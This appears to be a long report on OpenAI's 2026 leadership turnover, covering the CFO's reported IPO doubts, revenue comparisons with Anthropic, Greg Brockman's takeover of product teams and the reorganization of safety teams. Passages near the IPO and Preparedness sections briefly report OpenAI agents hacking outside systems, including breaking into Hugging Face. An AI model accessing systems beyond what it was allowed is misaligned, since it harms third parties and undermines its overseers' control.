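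Narayanan led engineering for business customers, the area OpenAI most wanted to expand. In a statement that NewsX (2026) published, he said he was leaving because recent and upcoming product launches made it a good moment to step back, and because he wanted to spend time with his aging parents in India before deciding what to do next. He thanked Altman, Brockman and Simo. WIRED described his and Peebles's departures as unrelated to Weil's.

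Narayanan had told OpenAI's leaders of his decision at the start of April, when Lightcap also changed jobs. He had worked under Lightcap until Simo's January reorganization. He may have had less authority after that, even as his field became more important to the company. But he did not mention any loss of authority, and the timing is weak evidence against the family reasons he gave.

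## The finance chief, the chief executive and the date of the IPO

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was one of three executives who took over the business side when Simo went on leave on April 3, 2026. Two days later, The Information reported that Friar and Altman disagreed about how soon the company should go public and how much computing power it should promise to buy. Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, while Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI would not be ready that year.

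Finance chiefs often urge caution on chief executives, but Friar and Altman would have to sell this IPO to investors together. In *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, Zitron asked the investor Paul Kedrosky about the report, and Kedrosky could not recall another finance chief of a major technology company reportedly objecting to its IPO plans. Zitron is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but the article is useful because it quotes The Information at length.

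### What The Information reported in April

According to one person who had spoken to Friar, she thought OpenAI still had too much procedural and organizational work to do before it could go public, and she saw risks in its spending commitments. She wasn't yet sure whether the company would need to spend so much on AI servers, or whether its revenue, which was growing more slowly than before, would support the cost.

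Altman reportedly wanted OpenAI to go public quickly so that it would list before Anthropic and benefit from investors' appetite for AI, Fahrutdinov wrote in *OpenAI's leadership is at odds over an IPO in 2026*. Both companies would be asking many of the same funds for very large sums, so the funds might have less left to invest in whichever company listed second.

The Information also reported that Altman had kept Friar at a distance. She answered to Simo, who was then away, instead of Altman. Altman had left Friar out of conversations with investors and meetings on important financial decisions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026) relayed that one of these meetings was with a major investor about buying servers. Nusca quoted the remark that Friar's absence was "notable and awkward", since she had taken part in an earlier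 conversation on the same topic.

The server meeting is the most serious detail because Friar's doubts were about servers. Friedman argued in *OpenAI’s Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen* that a company can survive an odd reporting line or a cautious finance chief, but that OpenAI had several such problems at once and little time to list. Still, the account of Friar's doubts comes from one anonymous person, and it is unclear why Altman left her out of the meeting. He may have wanted to avoid her objections, or he may have seen talks with big investors as his own job.

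### Two denials

Altman and Friar answered The Information with a joint statement, which Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI’s Executives Divided on its IPO?* quoted. They said they were "fully aligned" that lasting access to computing power was central to OpenAI's strategy, and that they had "both been directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year.

This contradicts the report only in part. Friar could have helped decide on every large contract and still missed a meeting with an investor. Two people can also agree that computing power is essential but disagree about how much to buy. Neither remark is about the date of the IPO.

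On April 27, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year, as well as its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users. Friar had warned colleagues that the company might have trouble funding future computing contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that board members had also begun to look harder at the data center agreements and had questioned Altman's push for more capacity while growth was slowing.

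Financial Radars' *OpenAI Has Missed Key Growth Targets* relayed the Journal's account that Friar and the board initially backed Altman's deals, when ChatGPT looked unstoppable, but that user growth slowed late in 2025. If that is right, Friar became cautious because the figures got worse, which is what a company would want from a finance chief.

The second denial was blunter. Altman and Friar told Reuters, "This is ridiculous," and said, "We are totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can," according to Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*. Friar was now publicly endorsing the policy she had reportedly questioned. OpenAI dismissed the Journal's story as "prime clickbait", but The Next Web reported that shares in companies with close ties to OpenAI fell. The cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave lost more than 7% each, and SoftBank, a large investor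 in OpenAI, lost 10%.

PitchBook's analyst note *OpenAI* (2026) argued that the joint denial mattered more than the missed revenue because of what it suggested about OpenAI's governance. That seems to put too much weight on the denial, since a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to deny a rift whether or not there is one. It is more telling that two newspapers reported the same worry about computing contracts within a month, although both relied on anonymous sources and may have shared some of them.

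### What OpenAI planned to spend

OpenAI planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Fortune. That would average $120 billion a year over five years, about nine times the company's 2025 revenue. Business Chief cited predictions that OpenAI would spend over $200 billion more than it took in before it began to generate cash.

Investors and lenders would have to cover the difference. In March, OpenAI had arranged to raise $122 billion, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, in the funding round that valued it at a record $852 billion. That money would cover only about 60% of a $200 billion cash burn.

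Friar saw this as a reason to go public eventually. "At our scale, raising equity forever doesn't make any sense," she said. She noted that a public company could use convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, and investment-grade debt, the cheaper borrowing available to companies that lenders consider safe. She also called computing power "the big competitive weapon". She and Altman therefore both wanted an IPO and a great deal of computing power. Their reported disagreement was about the date of the IPO and perhaps the amount of computing power, a narrower dispute than some headlines implied.

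There was a good argument for buying computing power early. OpenAI told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, had been lower than projected in 2025. Demand had exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy more expensive computing power at the last minute. If Altman reserved too little computing power again, OpenAI would have to pay more for it later or turn customers away.

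An AI company has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Zitron quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said data centers take a year or two to build or reserve. Amodei said that if a company bought computing power expecting $1 trillion in annual revenue but earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Friar was reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

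The next two quarters' results gave each of them some support. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion, and the loss rose to $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. Adjusted losses usually exclude some real costs, such as paying employees in shares, so the full loss was probably larger.

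The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cited. Growth had returned, as Altman's plan required, but OpenAI was no closer in dollar terms to paying for its own expansion.

### Why Anthropic's figures are hard to compare

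Investors kept comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which published its accounts on November 2 in its own IPO filing. The table uses the figures Dina reported. The first-quarter amounts, and Anthropic's for the second quarter, are approximations calculated from growth rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion |
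| Third | $10 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic's revenue went from well below OpenAI's to about 70% above it in a single quarter, but the two companies count sales differently. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the payment. Anthropic counts the full payment, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, a company using Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while one using OpenAI's records $80 of revenue. Both are left with $80, but the first looks bigger.

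The difference in method exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue, but it can't explain the gap in losses, because it doesn't affect a company's profit or loss in dollars. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million. On an adjusted basis, it made a profit equal to 15% of its revenue, while OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue. The companies may make different adjustments, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap.

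Comparisons of annualized revenue are even less reliable. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example by multiplying the latest month by twelve, and each company chooses its own method. For a fast-growing company, the result is far more than it has yet earned in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), and reached about $50 billion at the end of September. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $22 billion.

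Even so, these numbers affected share prices. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*, reported that the $50 billion was about $20 billion less than outsiders had expected, and that Anthropic had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July. The article noted that investors compared the companies even though their methods differed. When the figure came out on October 8, Nvidia's shares fell 2.9%, and shares of Broadcom, which was designing a custom chip with OpenAI, fell 4.4%. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, also linked the fall in AI shares to the news.

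### The listing moves to 2027

OpenAI took its first formal step toward an IPO two months after the reports of a rift. On June 8 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, a filing that the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews before the public can see it. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) said the company was announcing this only because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI had not decided when to list, and said "it may be a while" because some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

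Later reports on the timing were mixed. On June 10, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman had given employees that timeline, which allowed for a listing in either 2026 or the first half of 2027. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). Anthropic had by then reached a valuation of $965 billion in its latest funding round, as RTTNews noted, so OpenAI would have been listing as the less valuable of the two.

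On August 19, Friar told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," according to two people who spoke to CNBC. She said it could happen in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect," by which she seems to have meant that growth would have to keep speeding up. She had some grounds for optimism, since annualized revenue had already risen 35% that quarter.

Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's finance chief also played down the importance of the IPO, calling it "another fundraise." She said the money raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility, and employees shouldn't worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race." In April, Altman had reportedly wanted to go public quickly, partly to beat Anthropic.

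Three weeks later, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO. "I would say not 2026," he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, in an interview. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation. Altman said it would be an ill-advised time to go public "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) stressed that market conditions were not the cause of the delay.

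Safety was a plausible reason to delay the IPO, but probably not the only one. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems over the summer, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had just set off public calls to slow AI development. But OpenAI was reportedly weighing a delay in June, before the hacking, and Friar still considered a 2026 listing possible in August, after it. Slow growth in the second quarter and Altman's wish for a higher valuation had already made a delay attractive.

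By November, OpenAI was again talking about an IPO in 2027. Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 that the company would be ready for one that year, and he said yes when asked whether it could really happen. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI was also negotiating a private round of about $30 billion that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion. It wanted the money partly for data centers and partly in case the IPO slipped again, and it hoped to finish the round before Anthropic's shares began trading.

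OpenAI was still private at the start of December. On December 4, The Guardian reported that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase sales since September. Technology shares fell again, according to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quoted the article. The growth that Friar had made a condition for an earlier listing had slowed.

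### Friar's caution and her standing

Early in the year, Friar reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI would not be ready for an IPO in 2026. She was right about the date, and Altman was saying much the same in public by September, but it is less clear that she was right about the reasons. OpenAI had prepared a draft filing by June, so the procedural work was at least well advanced, although a draft can need many months of revision. Altman never publicly gave the spending commitments as a reason for the delay.

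Friar's doubt about whether revenue would support those commitments was still unresolved in December. The third quarter was much better than the spring had suggested, but the reported slowdown that followed was worse. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not defaulted on any of its large computing contracts, but it could pay for them only by raising more money. It was seeking another $30 billion about seven months after raising $122 billion. That fits Friar's concern, but it also shows that investors were willing to keep investing at a much higher valuation than before, so Altman's bet that OpenAI could find the money had not failed.

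Friar also kept her job, though The Information's newsletter had said in April that she seemed vulnerable to replacement and that she and Altman could hardly be credible pitching an IPO together. Her public role grew. She announced the timetable to employees in August and presented OpenAI's growth at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 8, and Estrada expected her to play a leading part in the IPO. She also spoke, along with Brockman and Sottiaux, on OpenAI's November 10 call with investors about its third-quarter results.

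None of this proves that Altman brought Friar back into the meetings he had reportedly kept her out of. A finance chief can present results to investors without having much influence over what the company buys. But dismissing Friar during the review of a draft IPO filing would have alarmed investors, so she had some protection that other executives lacked. Friar stopped reporting to Simo when Simo left in July, but that alone did not mean Friar reported to Altman again.

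## Product teams pass from Fidji Simo to Greg Brockman

When Simo went on medical leave on April 3, 2026, she told staff she would be away for several weeks and left Brockman in charge of OpenAI's products. Six weeks later, the company made that arrangement permanent. Simo gave up her job in July without returning from leave, and by the end of August Brockman was running most of OpenAI's daily operations.

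### The memo of May 15

Brockman announced the new structure, which officially made him head of all product work, in a memo to staff on May 15. He wrote that OpenAI's strategy for the year was to commit fully to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) quoted his plan to "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all".

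According to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, the merged organization also took in the API, which outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Brockman kept his responsibility for AI infrastructure, including the Stargate data centers, so he ran both the products and the program meant to supply their computing power.

The company divided product work into four areas under him, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* listed with their leaders.

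| Area | Leader | Job before the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Head of Codex |
| Products for businesses and critical industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander | Head of health products |
| Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of Applications |

Sottiaux gained the most, because he would now build the common base for everything OpenAI sold to consumers, businesses and developers. Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth to more than 900 million weekly users, moved from OpenAI's best-known product to the customers it most wanted. Raji kept advertising, which Simo had given him in January. Barret Zoph, whom Simo had put in charge of the push to sell to businesses, also in January, was not among the four leaders.

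OpenAI told TechCrunch that Simo had worked with Brockman on the changes and would return, but it gave no date. It was unclear what role she would return to, because Brockman had permanently taken over products, which had been a large part of her job. OpenAI may have wanted her back only on the business side, or it may already have doubted that she would return at all.

### One product instead of two

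ChatGPT started as a chatbot for everyone, and Codex as a tool for programmers. As both became able to carry out longer tasks, their features began to overlap. The Next Web argued that the old structure had made the teams compete for engineers, computing power and attention, and that a single product would be easier to explain to investors before an IPO.

Brockman had complained on a podcast that OpenAI's supply of computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". A merger only partly solves that problem. It saves engineers from building the same feature twice, but an agent that works for an hour needs the same chips in any app. If hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users began to use agents, OpenAI would need far more computing power.

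OpenAI planned to build the combined product on Codex, its coding agent. It would first extend Codex to office work and later bring in ChatGPT and the Atlas browser, although ChatGPT had many more users. That order helps explain why Sottiaux got the central job.

In May, OpenAI had no launch date for the superapp. On July 23, the company took a step toward it by adding a voice model to the ChatGPT desktop app so that office workers could direct their agents by speaking. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman* that Brockman called voice "the interface of the future" at a press event that day. Forlini doubted that speech could fully replace typing, especially for detailed editing or code review.

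In *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, an interview for The Verge's podcast, the site's AI reporter Hayden Field said that consumer, business, health and personal finance products handle data in extremely different ways and expected tension between them. For example, an employer may insist that company files stay separate from its workers' private chats, which is harder to guarantee when both pass through the same app.

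### Brockman before 2026

Brockman dropped out of MIT to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer. He left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI and led the building of its early computing infrastructure. But he lost most of his management duties after Altman became chief executive in 2019, according to *OpenAI高管离职潮背后 布罗克曼重掌大权备战IPO* (2026), a summary from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

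Field thought that Brockman became Altman's right hand by quitting when the board removed Altman in November 2023, before anyone knew whether Altman would return. Altman had just learned that he could not trust several of the people closest to him.

Brockman began a sabbatical in August 2024, as other senior staff were leaving OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Two months later, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in The Information that he would return to a changed company. Murati had left, OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to $157 billion, and Altman had consolidated his power. They said the new test for Brockman was whether he could coexist with Altman.

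Brockman returned in November 2024 and rebuilt his position through his work on data centers. A year later, Fortune (2025) called him OpenAI's "builder-in-chief" and one of the biggest power brokers in AI, because he was arranging the deals that would decide where much of the world's computing power went. That same month, The Information reported that he spent most of his time writing code. Neither description includes running ChatGPT or selling it to businesses, so the jobs he took on in 2026 were largely new to him.

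The Verge's *It’s Greg Brockman’s OpenAI now* quoted a description of Brockman as an "engineering workhorse". Field said that employees saw him as a can-do person and that he was fairly well respected.

Before 2019, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sometimes pushed back against Altman. Field reports that they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political ambitions. Those exchanges became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form.

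The case also made parts of Brockman's diary public. In 2017 he wrote that OpenAI's commitment to being a nonprofit would have been "a lie" if it became a company with a public purpose three months later. According to Field, Brockman wrote in other entries that he had put everything into OpenAI and needed to be in charge in some way. These are old private notes, and many founders probably have similar thoughts, but they show that he wanted to lead the company long before 2026.

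Brockman's politics were a more recent source of friction. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, and Altman said publicly that the donation was personal. Field thought Brockman's support could help OpenAI in Washington but hurt him with employees, since many tech workers Field had interviewed were angry at executives who did not speak out against the administration. OpenAI would also find it harder to distance itself from his donations now that he ran its daily operations. Field described this as a risk, but named no employee who had left because of it.

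### Simo's exit

On July 9, Simo announced on X that she would give up her full-time role and become a part-time adviser. She had gone on leave after an illness she had lived with for seven years severely worsened. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) quoted her as writing that recovery "would be much longer and more complex than I had anticipated".

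Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, called Simo's exit a huge loss for a company preparing for an IPO. She had already taken Instacart public and had been the most senior executive below Altman.

OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement for Simo. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) relayed two reports about who would take over her work. CNBC's unnamed sources said Brockman would keep the product work and called him the company's new second-in-command. Bloomberg, citing a memo from Simo to staff, reported that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide her duties. The reports are compatible, since Simo had run both products and business functions. Dresser, who had shared the business side with Friar and Kwon since April, was not among the three people Bloomberg named.

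There is good evidence that Simo left because of her health. The Key Executives reported that a doctor diagnosed her with POTS in 2019, long before she joined OpenAI, and nobody on the record has given another reason. After leaving, she gave her first interview about ChronicleBio, her startup, which studies blood samples from people with chronic diseases, including her own. It had raised $15 million and collected more than 3,500 vials of blood. But her illness does not by itself explain why OpenAI permanently gave her product work to Brockman in May, while still saying she would return.

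In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that Simo had not fully stepped back. According to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, two people close to the company said she remained active in the background and spoke to staff almost every day. A person familiar with OpenAI's internal power structure said she was still directing things behind the scenes. OpenAI replied that she was carrying out her advisory role as planned.

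The claim of almost daily contact is plausible and consistent with OpenAI's answer. Advisers talk to the people they advise, and OpenAI had said that Simo helped plan the May reorganization while on leave. The claim that she was still in control is much weaker. It came from one anonymous person, and Brockman was visibly making the large decisions at the time, including the decision to tell Dresser that her time at the company was ending. Staff who had worked for Simo may have kept asking for her opinion because they were unsure of their new managers, which would have given her some influence without formal authority.

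### From a consumer business to agents for work

OpenAI had hired Simo in 2025 to turn ChatGPT into a consumer business that could compete with Google. Altman described that ambition in a podcast interview in the summer of 2026. He credited the investor Peter Thiel with the argument that ChatGPT, like Google's search page, was powerful because people could type anything into an empty box and get a useful result. Advertising had made Google one of the most profitable companies in the world, and Simo had led much of Meta's work on making money from its products.

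Under Brockman, OpenAI concentrated on coding and business customers, where its main rival was Anthropic. He told reporters in July that he had spent the previous year on computing power and building models, but was now focused on the "compute-powered economy", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). By August, Friar was telling investors that OpenAI's enterprise business had outgrown its consumer business, according to a CNBC report that Parekh cited.

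The strategy changed while Simo was still in charge. She gave the order to stop side quests in March and announced the superapp before she went on leave, so it would be misleading to call the earlier strategy hers and the later one Brockman's. In May, OpenAI changed who would carry out the strategy and combined teams that had worked separately. It kept advertising, though as one part of Raji's area.

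The consumer business still needed attention. The Next Web cited web traffic figures from SimilarWeb showing that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI services had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while Google Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%. The whole market was growing, so ChatGPT was not necessarily losing users, but people now had a serious alternative.

By late August, OpenAI was partly reversing course. Field said the company was being advised to distinguish itself from Anthropic before the IPO, because investors might see little reason to buy shares in a smaller copy. ChatGPT was the obvious difference, since many people used its name for AI in general. OpenAI was also developing a device with Jony Ive, but Field doubted that many people would want a visible AI gadget, because several companies had already failed with one and the public was increasingly hostile to AI. Brockman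 now had to compete with Anthropic for businesses and with Google for consumers, using a limited supply of chips.

### What Brockman controlled by late August

In the Verge interview, Field listed the parts of OpenAI that Brockman controlled. Brockman set product strategy for the whole company and oversaw all four areas from the May memo, which covered ChatGPT, Codex, business products, health, shopping, personal finance, advertising, data science and growth. He also oversaw what OpenAI called its "scaling" arm, which Parekh described as virtually every part of the commercial operation. The infrastructure team reported to him too, after changes in the data center organization.

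Few executives had responsibilities as broad as Brockman's, but he did not oversee everything. Chen and Pachocki still ran research, which Altman had kept for himself in 2025, and Bloomberg reported in July that part of Simo's work had gone to Friar and Kwon. An executive's public remark, relayed by 中财网, that everyone ultimately reported to Brockman was therefore an exaggeration. Field noted that the marketing chief's exit added little to Brockman's power, and Simo had assigned marketing to Kwon in April.

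Brockman may have risen because people kept leaving. Field did not think he had a master plan, but said he had been able to use the vacuum others left. Simo's absence gave him the biggest opening. Parekh likewise wrote that each wave of exits expanded Brockman's authority. The events of April, July and August fit this explanation.

That explanation fits March and May less well. OpenAI gave Brockman temporary charge of the product overhaul on March 19, while Simo was still working, and made him permanent head of product in May, while it still said she would return. Altman must have had other reasons for choosing him. One was Brockman's experience of building large systems, since the superapp was a difficult engineering project, and another was probably trust. 凤凰网科技 reported that people saw Brockman as Altman's most trusted deputy, and after 2023 Altman had good reason to value that in anyone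 with so much power.

A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", a term for founders who get involved at every level of a company instead of leaving the details to managers. He was meeting more customers and teams than ever. When OpenAI named a new revenue chief in August, Brockman gave the company's statement, although Altman had often made announcements of this importance.

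Brockman defended the turnover on CNBC, calling OpenAI "a very resilient organization" that had gone through different leaders in different eras, and said that he and Altman were the constants. Field thought this was mostly something Brockman had to say. Employees who keep getting new bosses lose time working out who decides what, even if the new structure is better in the long run. Brockman's argument is stronger for recent hires such as Dresser than for Lightcap, who had been at the company for eight years.

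### What Altman kept for himself

Altman remained chief executive, and Brockman reported only to him. Field said that Altman was concentrating on the IPO and OpenAI's long-term direction and had only a few direct reports. Research stayed outside Brockman's organization. Heath reported in 2025 that Altman also planned to stay directly involved in computing power and Ive's hardware project, but by August 2026 the infrastructure team reported to Brockman.

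Brockman was the third executive in 14 months, after Lightcap and Simo, whom Altman had put in charge of the daily running of a large part of OpenAI. Altman still wanted to spend his time on research and long-term plans, but he had not found a lasting arrangement for managing the rest of the company. Unlike Simo, Brockman also controlled the data centers.

Altman also kept the final say on how to divide computing power between research and products, since only he had authority over both. Researchers and product teams had fought over computing power all year. Brockman could settle a dispute between ChatGPT and Codex, but he could not overrule Chen or Pachocki, who did not report to him.

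In answer to a host's question, Field speculated that Brockman might replace Altman as chief executive within two years, perhaps if the IPO went badly and Altman became chairman. Field added that Altman liked being in charge and would resist leaving. No public evidence shows that Altman planned to step aside or that Brockman was trying to replace him.

### Brockman's role from September to December

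Brockman, who in 2025 had mostly spoken in public about data centers, became more prominent as a spokesman in the fall. The day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Thompson (2026) published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, a long conversation about the new model, the company's history and the difficulty of making AI behave as its makers intend. In November, Brockman spoke for OpenAI on its IPO plans and third-quarter results.

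Brockman was still shaping OpenAI's products in November, when The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* described him as steering the company into the cybersecurity market and toward a confrontation over AI safety. OpenAI had announced no change to his product role by the beginning of December, nearly seven months after the memo that made it permanent.

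## Safety teams are split, merged and given new leaders

In 2025, Altman kept safety, research and computing under his own control. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was three levels below him. The previous head of safety and the head of ethics had left, and OpenAI was disputing a newspaper report that it had disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks.

Several groups at OpenAI worked on safety, and the Safety Systems team had the broadest role. According to an OpenAI job listing, *Program Manager, Safety*, the team handled evaluations, safeguards and decisions about deploying models. It also did red teaming, or attacking the company's own models to find their weaknesses.

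| Group | Its work | Leader before the changes | Position by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Joshua Achiam | Closed |
| Safety Systems | Testing models and building safeguards | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain, reporting to Mia Glaese |
| Alignment | Getting models to act as their makers intend | Mia Glaese | Glaese, now also in charge of safety |
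| Preparedness | Assessing severe and catastrophic risks | Dylan Scandinaro, from February | Separate leaders for each kind of risk, all under Jain |

### The mission alignment team closes

OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team first. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the story, reporting that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams "in recent weeks". Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

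Both The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Gizmodo date the team's closure to February 2026, but it may have happened slightly earlier. Altman announced the team on September 25, 2024, the day Murati resigned, and The Next Web wrote that the team lasted 16 months, which would put its end in late January. It is safer to say that the public learned of the closure in February.

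The closure of mission alignment was probably less serious than both outlets make it sound by describing the team as the successor to Superalignment, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024. Superalignment studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Mission alignment had seven people and the job of promoting OpenAI's mission, so it can't have been the company's main protection against a dangerous model.

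### A new head for the Preparedness team

At about the same time, in late December 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI was hiring for a more important safety job, head of preparedness. He warned applicants, "This will be a stressful job". It paid $555,000 a year plus shares, according to Fortune (2025).

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the new head of preparedness would be responsible for carrying out the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out how OpenAI tracks abilities that could make a model severely harmful, such as hacking, and how it decides what protections the model then needs. The newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that an earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had quietly stepped down after less than a year and returned to hands-on technical work.

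Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, and called him "by far the best candidate". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* also quoted Scandinaro as writing that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to deal with them.

The framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. Fortune (2026) explained that OpenAI can release a model rated below High without major protections. A High rating is supposed to bring tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and protection against deceptive behavior when OpenAI's own researchers use the model heavily. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness team therefore seemed secure in the spring, since it had a well-paid new leader and OpenAI still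 publicly relied on the framework.

### Research and safety under one executive

In the second week of July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety, a new position. Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change to staff in a memo seen by Zeff, who reported it in WIRED on July 10. Jain would be interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

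Heidecke told staff that same week that he was leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led Safety Systems since 2024. In 2025, Heath had expected Heidecke to report directly to Altman. If he did, the reorganization moved his job two levels down, since Glaese reported to Chen and Chen to Altman. But since March 2025 OpenAI had described the safety of new models as part of Chen's job, so Heidecke may already have been working under Chen.

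Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. As a result, he wrote, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". OpenAI also told Business Insider that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the possible effects on safety.

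Two other people with long safety experience left in July. Achiam, who had become chief futurist about five months earlier, told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years of safety research. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left.

None of this establishes why they left. In a New Yorker profile earlier in the year, Altman explained such exits in general by saying that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* called this the most telling explanation yet for the rift between OpenAI's commercial side and its safety researchers. Altman's candid remark doesn't explain why Heidecke in particular left. He did so after a reorganization that placed Glaese over his teams, and managers often leave when a company puts someone above them. Gizmodo, which mocked the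 turnover, conceded that there was no direct evidence OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left next, after less than a year, the Financial Times reported in the second week of August. Axios, citing WIRED, reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* cited a person who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. The comment was about OpenAI as a whole and followed a month in which its sales and product leaders had also changed.

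### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

A few days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. In the weeks before, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Seetharaman, the company had also paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defenses.

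OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. The Next Web kept *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) online, with the denial at the top, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

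In both accounts, biological and cyber risks have different leaders. The work continued, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but stopped leading Preparedness after about five months to study the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He may be the self-improvement leader the spokesperson mentioned, although the company did not name the three leaders.

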